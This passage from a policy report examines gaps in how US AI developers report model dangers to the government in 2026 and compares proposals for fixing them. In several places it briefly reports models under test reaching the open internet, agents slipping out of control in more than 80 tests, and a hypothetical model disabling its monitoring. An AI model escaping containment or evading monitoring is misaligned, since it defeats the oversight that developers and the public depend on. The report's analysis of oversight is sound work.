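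Congress has also made the act hard to rely on. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, during a budget standoff, and it lapsed until November 12. Congress then renewed it only until January 30, 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse. The act did lapse again briefly. On February 3, President Trump signed a further extension, which applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. In September, Congress extended the act again, to December 11, as part of a stopgap spending bill.

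The lapse in 2025 seems to have had little effect on sharing. Computer Weekly described its impact as limited. Errol Weiss, security chief of the health care industry's threat-sharing group, saw almost no change among its members, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. This is evidence against the claim that sharing collapses without the act. But those members already had years of practice, and the lapse was short. A developer with a new kind of finding and no routine for sharing it might well wait for its lawyers' approval.

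Industry groups were more worried about 2026. In July they wrote to House leaders that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would be "fundamentally at risk" without the act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The groups had an interest in keeping the immunity, but they said the administration held the view that Gold Eagle depends on it.

Most of the resistance to a long renewal comes from Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that he wants any such renewal to include a provision on free speech. The House has tried to bypass him through the annual defense bill. Section 1706 of its version would extend the act to 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to share threat indicators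 in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The section also deals with AI that companies use for cybersecurity, which is a separate issue from what a model can do in biology.

As of December 5, 2026, the act had six days left in force. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step on a bill meant to include government funding and possibly the defense bill. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that the text was not yet public and that the parties were still arguing over whether to cut off money for the Iran war. Negotiators were also discussing funding the government into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. A stopgap could extend the act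 for a few more months, as earlier ones did, but only if Congress includes an extension in it.

### Hiring people who can read the reports

A lawful report can still reach an agency where nobody can understand it. CAISI's small staff is one example. The Institute for Law & AI found that even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months. A top secret clearance can add at least as long again if the agency waits to start the process. If an agency decided to hire an expert after seeing a worrying result, the expert would start work long after the 30-day test period had ended.

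Each of the faster ways to bring outside experts into government is limited. One program lets agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits and split the cost, but it excludes for-profit companies, where most of the relevant experts work. Agencies can also appoint a company's engineer as a temporary consultant, but the engineer may not do work that regular employees already do. Another route allows a wider range of work, but the agency can't split the engineer's salary with the company.

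Conflict-of-interest rules make borrowing staff from developers even harder. An engineer on loan from OpenAI might own shares in the company and be asked to judge a report about Anthropic's model. Ethics rules could require the engineer to sell the shares or stay out of the case, and most people would not sell them for a few weeks of public service. Agencies can grant waivers or keep the engineer away from certain files, but they have to decide case by case.

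Agencies can also bring in contractors, who are mostly exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules for individual employees. If the agency already has a suitable contract in place, people can start within weeks, or a month or two at most. Setting up a new one generally takes several months. Federal guidance also requires the agency to have enough experts of its own to judge the contractors' work, and an agency that lacks AI experts may not meet that requirement.

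The evidence for these delays is fairly good because it comes from interviews with people who have worked with the system. The interviews show how long the government takes to get help, but not how many warnings it has misread while waiting.

### Overlapping agencies and the missing translator

In late 2026, a developer with a worrying hacking result could take it to CAISI, the NSA, CISA, the FBI or Gold Eagle. Emil Michael's planned reporting system would add another choice. This overlap can be useful because one office may notice what another misses, but it can also leave each office assuming that another has taken charge. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information may not reach those who need it because nobody is clearly responsible for receiving or acting on it.

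Officials get around these barriers mainly through personal contacts and the TRAINS Taskforce. These channels work well until someone involved changes jobs. The results are uneven, and CISA's late access to Mythos may be one example.

Someone also has to turn technical results into advice. Suppose a test shows that a new model solves 70% of a set of hacking challenges. A senior Pentagon official wants to know whether China could use such a model to shut down the port that supplies a Pacific base, how soon, and what to do this week. The evaluator can explain the test but may know nothing about the port. An intelligence analyst may know China's plans but not whether the challenges resemble real control systems. Unless the two talk to each other, the official gets either a test score that doesn't answer those questions or a warning without evidence.

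AI companies and intelligence agencies may not use words in the same way. Under the intelligence community's writing standards, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. An AI company may call a danger "likely" in a safety report without having a specific probability in mind. The published parts of the 2026 orders don't make any office responsible for translating between the two. In practice, this falls to whoever happens to understand both sides, and those people are the hardest to hire.

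### Reasons for a company to keep quiet

Managers also have to consider how a report could hurt their company. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear that it will lead to penalties or lawsuits, or help their competitors. The Forum's members would benefit from lighter penalties, so its argument is not neutral evidence. Still, companies will plausibly say less in a voluntary forum if anything they mention there can trigger a formal duty to report.

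**Regulation and delayed releases.** Warning the government that a model is dangerous also gives officials a reason to regulate it. Lawfare reports that after Mythos, some officials floated licensing, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested making developers prove that models are safe before release, as drug companies do. Anthropic's loss of two models in June is the clearest evidence that a report to the government can keep a product off the market. But Amazon made that report, and Anthropic responded by promising to tell the government more.

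**Lawsuits.** California's case against OpenAI shows that a company's disclosures can appear in a complaint against it. There is no proof that any other developer has reported less because of the case.

**Lost contracts.** AI company employees predicted that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would discourage others from voicing doubts, but nobody has shown that it did.

**Competition and reputation.** CSET predicted that companies would resist disclosing advanced capabilities for competitive reasons and hesitate to disclose embarrassing incidents. In November 2025, CNAS predicted that voluntary sharing would probably become less adequate as companies had more to lose from openness. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed embarrassing incidents, though the victim in OpenAI's case had already made it public.

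Companies' silence about security findings is hard to study because outsiders cannot count what is successfully withheld. The closest public example is OpenAI's apparent silence after a team noticed in May that models under test had reached the open internet. OpenAI's managers may have feared the consequences, or the team may not have thought the matter important enough to report.

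## What still goes unreported and the proposed remedies

In December 2026, almost all of a US developer's reports to the government were voluntary, and some kinds of knowledge had no regular channel. Researchers and the head of one AI company have proposed remedies, but they disagree about who should receive the reports and whether reporting should be mandatory.

### The gaps as of December 2026

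| Information | Main channel | Recipient | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of a model due for release | CAISI agreements; the June 2026 cyber framework | CAISI; NSA | No |
| Dangers of a model used only inside the company | Regular summaries under California's SB 53; private briefings | California's emergency office; any agency the company calls | Only the summaries, and only from the largest developers |
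| Biological and chemical findings | CAISI agreements | CAISI | No |
| Hostile users and distillation | Private referrals and briefings | FBI, CISA or NSA | No |
| Incidents that meet SB 53's narrow definition | SB 53 | California's emergency office | Yes |
| Near misses and worrying behavior in training | None yet; the Super Intelligence Force is building a reporting system | A Pentagon official and the task force, once the system is ready | No law requires it |
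| Open-weight and foreign models | CAISI's own tests after release | CAISI | No |

Developers usually use their most advanced models internally before anyone outside the company can. In May 2026, IAPS warned that CAISI's testing agreements appeared to cover only models that companies meant to release. The June order has a similar limit. Its 30-day test period is counted back from a planned release to outside partners, so the period never begins for a model with no release date.

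This gap may be growing. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If managers agree and keep those models in-house, tests tied to a release will miss the most dangerous ones.

The government learns about some internal models because companies choose to share the information. OpenAI and Anthropic told it about the cryptographic weaknesses, and Anthropic has promised designated agencies early access to models with important new abilities. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues that governments should be told even earlier, before training starts, so that testers can plan their work and officials are less likely to overreact to a surprise. Biden's reporting requirement provided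 this kind of notice, and no federal rule has replaced it.

The June order does not cover findings in biology or chemistry. A company with an agreement can report such findings to CAISI, but no public rule requires CAISI to pass them to the Pentagon laboratory or health agency that could prepare a defense. Lawyers may also stop a company from reporting at all. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a Center for a New American Security report, describes one frontier developer that reportedly received legal advice against working with the government on chemical, biological and nuclear assessments because of concerns about liability and regulation. The account is secondhand, but it is one of the few reported cases of legal fears discouraging a company from sharing this kind of information.

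The number of developers without testing agreements has fallen. In November 2025, Egan and colleagues noted that Google's and xAI's latest model documentation did not mention sharing information with the government. Both companies signed agreements with CAISI six months later. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* concluded that every major US frontier lab was now taking part. The five companies with agreements did not include Meta or Amazon, so that conclusion depends on the definition of "major". The Next Web described CAISI's leverage as reputational and political, and argued that the administration's preference for light regulation weakened any threat of legislation.

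The June program does not cover open-weight models. CAISI can download and test one after its release, but by then everyone else can too. Foreign developers have no duty to tell US agencies anything beforehand. Reports from American companies partly make up for this because, as Egan and colleagues point out, the abilities of the leading models tend to appear soon afterward in foreign, cheaper or open-weight ones. Agencies can therefore use a warning about an American model to predict what Chinese models will be able to do, unless a Chinese developer reaches the dangerous ability first.

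Near misses are easy to leave unreported because nobody has been hurt and outsiders often don't know about them. No federal rule required OpenAI to tell the NSA or the Pentagon about the more than 80 times it lost control of agents in tests. A military buyer would want to know if, during training, a model had tried to disable its monitoring. IAPS wanted CAISI's remit to include the risk of losing control of a model and the use of AI to automate AI research, which suggests that CAISI's testing did not reliably cover either.

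Other findings reach only one agency, and the published text of NSPM-11 dropped the old rule on sharing test results. Congress has weaker access to such findings. CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations in June, and no regular report on developers' warnings appears to have replaced them. A long-standing law requires intelligence agencies to keep the two intelligence committees informed of their activities, but a company's warning about its own model may not count as an intelligence activity, and the law does not cover the committees that oversee CAISI.

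### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

In July 2026, Rebecca Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, called for an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body with secure rooms, classified computers and a core of cleared experts. Her proposal focuses on the gap in biology.

Companies would send the center suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and answers, test results, and evidence of foreign targeting, but not trade secrets or logs that identify users. Analysts would compare this material with secret intelligence and tell companies what to look for, using tear lines and one-time briefings. The center would also run classified tests and assess whether publishing particular research could help someone build a weapon. Companies would help govern the center. They would pool anonymized data there instead of exchanging it with one another, which would reduce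 antitrust risk.

In the hypothetical case of the foreign weapons institute with a storage problem, the center could see both the CIA's intelligence and the odd questions a developer had noticed.

Hersman modeled her proposed center partly on the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which the government created in 2004 after investigators found that information about the September 11 plot had been scattered among agencies. Her center would also bring together information from different agencies, but it would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce the law. She would start with biological threats and leave existing channels in place, because she wants to fill gaps rather than centralize everything.

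The NCTC's history also gives civil libertarians a reason to worry. Congress created it to deal with international terrorism. A former member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, wrote in Lawfare about recommending in 2024 that the NCTC change its procedures to better respect the limits on its work on purely domestic terrorism. Senator Tom Cotton has since proposed a law with stricter limits. An AI center could face similar pressure to take on domestic work, because developers' records contain so many Americans' conversations.

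EPIC criticizes NSPM-11 more broadly for lacking an equivalent to NSM-25's framework, which banned some uses of AI in the security agencies and required extra checks on others. NSPM-11 also refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

Hersman anticipates much of this criticism by keeping identifiable logs out of the center and calling for strong civil liberties protections. But those protections need a basis in statute, since a president could drop a policy as easily as Trump dropped NSM-25. Hersman praises the NCTC's oversight for being written into law, yet she warns that plans requiring new legal authority may come too late. Congress could let the center start with anonymized data while legislators work on the statute.

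Removing users' identities would also make the center less useful. An analyst might see a worrying set of questions and be unable to tell whether they came from a foreign officer or a graduate student in Ohio. The FBI could seek a warrant to make the company identify the user, but that would take time and might require stronger evidence.

Hersman hoped that agencies would include the center in the partnerships that NSPM-11 required by October 3. None appears to have announced one.

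### A hub in the DNI's office

The IAPS proposal relies more on existing agencies. The White House would make the DNI's office the federal "fusion point" for information on AI risks. CAISI would contribute what it learned from companies and outside testers, and the DNI's office would add classified intelligence. The combined warnings would go to CISA, other agencies that defend networks, and industry, in versions each could lawfully read.

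IAPS also wants officials to agree in advance on signs that an AI capability is becoming dangerous and on a response to each, such as stronger export controls. An official who received a warning would then know how to respond. CAISI would negotiate new agreements to test models that companies keep to themselves. Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its 2026 appropriation.

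The plan deals most directly with findings that one agency receives but doesn't pass on. Its main weakness is that a single hub can hold up a warning, by mistake or because it is politically unwelcome. That risk has grown since October, when the DNI became chair of the White House's AI task force. The DNI now oversees much of the intelligence on AI dangers and helps run a policy that the warnings might call into question.

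Keeping the other channels open would reduce the danger. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a similar coordinator in 2024 and described it as a minimum for information sharing that wouldn't limit other exchanges. A developer could still call the NSA directly, and CAISI could still warn the Pentagon. The hub would be meant to ensure that somebody had seen all the reports.

### Intelligence for developers and a line for employees

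A hub is of little use if companies don't recognize what they have found. CSET argued in July 2025 that the government should tell companies more of what it knows. Under its proposal, intelligence agencies would share information on cyber threats and help companies protect their model weights. National laboratories would keep testing models against classified data about chemical and biological dangers. The Frontier Model Forum could be a contact point, so that agencies didn't have to deal with each member separately.

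In the other direction, a body such as CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security would receive sensitive findings and pass them on. For example, it would tell the Department of Homeland Security if outside testers found a sharp rise in a model's hacking ability. CSET also wanted a secure line for employees to report that a company was breaking its safety promises or threatening national security. Whistleblowers might receive financial compensation for damage to their careers.

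Agencies will worry that intelligence could leak from the companies that receive it. CSET warned that the Chinese government could steal American companies' models, and a company that can't protect its model may not be able to protect a secret report. CSET proposes sharing what can be shared safely. Advice on guarding a data center need not reveal a spy's identity, and classified tests can stay in government laboratories. This works well for general security but is less helpful to an investigator who needs to know which foreign institute to look for.

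CSET is also warier of secrecy than Hersman. It accepted that officials might want to keep a new capability quiet while they worked out a response, but it favored making even fairly sensitive findings public, because outside experts could help and too much secrecy might cause mistrust between countries. The December 2026 cryptography warning was a compromise of this kind, with the methods kept secret.

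### The CNAS plan for compulsory rules in reserve

CNAS would rely on voluntary reports for now but prepare in case they fail. Egan and colleagues wanted CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks, with $59.2 million a year. The White House science office and the National Security Council would run a working group that met regularly, not only in a crisis. The group would send Congress reports, quarterly at first, on AI progress, the remaining dangers and any new powers the agencies needed. Parts of the reports could be classified, and certain events could trigger a more detailed one. Of the plans covered here, this one deals most directly with Congress's lack of information.

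The paper also endorses the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An engineer who reported strange log entries could be protected even if the company had broken no law and safety was not part of the engineer's job.

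Officials would meanwhile draw up rules for compulsory reporting and testing, and use them if voluntary sharing proved inadequate. But outsiders can't tell a company that is hiding a danger from one with nothing to report. Whistleblowers and CAISI's own tests could expose some unreported dangers, which is why the parts of the plan belong together. The government arguably has one example already, because OpenAI apparently told no agency in May 2026 that models under test had reached the open internet. Without a trigger agreed in advance, officials could argue for months about whether one case was enough to justify compulsory rules.

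A reserve plan also needs reliable legal powers. Egan and colleagues suggested section 705 of the Defense Production Act as one option, but Congress had let the act's main powers lapse in September 2025, weeks before their report came out.

### Amodei's plan for compulsory assessments

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a federal law. It has five main parts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and the Greek outlet InfoCom:

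1. Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test advanced models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
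5. The government could stop training or use of a model whose abilities had passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

Evaluators would do more than the other plans to expose internal models and near misses. In a September essay, Amodei wanted them to check whether a company was following its stated safety practices, look at how it trained its models, and report incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. An evaluator reading OpenAI's logs in May could have raised the alarm weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But a report to a regulator might still not reach the NSA. Biden's reporting order had the same weakness, and a new law would have to say who else must see the reports.

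Anthropic itself has adopted some of the plan. It has evaluators inside the company and has put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It also plans to try a 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argued that large labs can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

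An earlier Anthropic proposal, published in June 2026, offers a good answer on costs. As The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes it, the framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a report on risks at least every six months. Few startups would be covered. Exempting small developers meets Sacks's objection but leaves part of the open-weight gap unfilled. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

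Sacks has also questioned the evaluators' independence, describing the evaluator METR as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" in a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Whether or not that is fair to METR, an evaluator that depends on a company for work has a reason to go easy on it. Licensing evaluators would help, as would a rule that someone other than the company chooses them.

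In the same post, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if their models frightened them. Amodei replies that a single company can put the public at risk by dropping its voluntary commitments.

Another objection is that delays could shrink the US lead over China. In June, Sacks said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If that estimate is right, a wait of 60 to 90 days would equal between a fifth and a half of the lead. Amodei would try to protect the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centers elsewhere. Losing the lead is a serious objection to the waiting period and the power to block models, but a much weaker one to risk assessments and evaluators, which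 could inform the government without delaying anything.

On a podcast in November, Sacks predicted that a federal department with power over releases would lead to "a surveillance and censorship state". He argued that officials could demand changes to a model's answers about politics before approving it. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), citing Reuters, also reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. As a possible safeguard, companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The objection is again to the power to approve models more than to a duty to report dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen.

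Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called even Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate". Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Officials would still need reports under a ban, because they would have to know when a company was getting close to the forbidden level.

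### Where the plans conflict

| Proposal | Voluntary or compulsory? | Who leads? | One center or several channels? | Could the government use reports for enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hersman | Voluntary | A new center built on intelligence agencies' facilities and powers | New center beside existing channels | No |
| IAPS | Voluntary | DNI's office, with CAISI | One federal hub | No rule proposed |
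| CSET | Voluntary at first, with laws if companies don't disclose enough | CAISI or another civilian body | Several channels | No rule proposed |
| Egan and colleagues | Voluntary, with compulsory rules in reserve | CAISI | Several channels, with a White House working group | Undecided; they suggest liability protection as an incentive |
| Amodei | Compulsory | Government agencies and licensed testers | Testing, assessments and evaluators inside companies | Yes; officials could block a model |

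Support for some mandatory rules is wider than the table shows. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* urged Congress to pass a national law that builds on those in California, New York and Illinois. Even Lawfare, which warned that licensing could hurt American companies competing with China, expected that some government review would be necessary.

A legal duty to report makes most sense for events that a company can identify and has reason to hide, such as the theft of model weights or an agent's escape. It works less well for an engineer's suspicion that a model is better at biology than its score suggests. The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would accept both mandatory and voluntary reports. The Frontier Model Forum would warn that mixing the two could damage the cooperation that voluntary sharing depends on.

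The choice between civilian and intelligence leadership depends partly on the subject. Hersman's case is strongest in biology and chemistry, because an ordinary civilian office can't compare a developer's findings with secret intelligence on weapons programs. An intelligence agency has little to add when an AI agent fills in government forms by mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a stronger version of CAISI that would lead national work on AI safety and coordinate crisis response. Companies might speak more freely to such an office than to an agency that breaks into foreign networks, although the office would still need classified support.

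Trust in the government matters whichever agency leads. In their assessment of NSPM-11, Nguyen and Horowitz both looked to Congress. Nguyen wanted it to write the memorandum's main safeguards into law, and Horowitz doubted that people would trust this White House to follow its own accountability rules.

The proposals conflict most sharply over enforcement. Hersman would bar officials from using shared threat data for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and would offer companies a safe harbor. Amodei would let the government block models and keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules. A careless company might use Hersman's safe harbor to escape punishment by reporting its own failures to the center, while the liability Amodei proposes might lead its lawyers to advise writing down as little as possible. Hersman's restriction would also need an exception for hostile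 users, since otherwise the center could learn of a planned attack and be unable to tell the FBI.

Congress could give AI developers' reports protection similar to that in the 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. That law generally bars the government from using information that came solely from a company's required report to regulate or penalize the company, but officials can still act on what they learn elsewhere. Such a rule would still have let California sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had already made the attack public.
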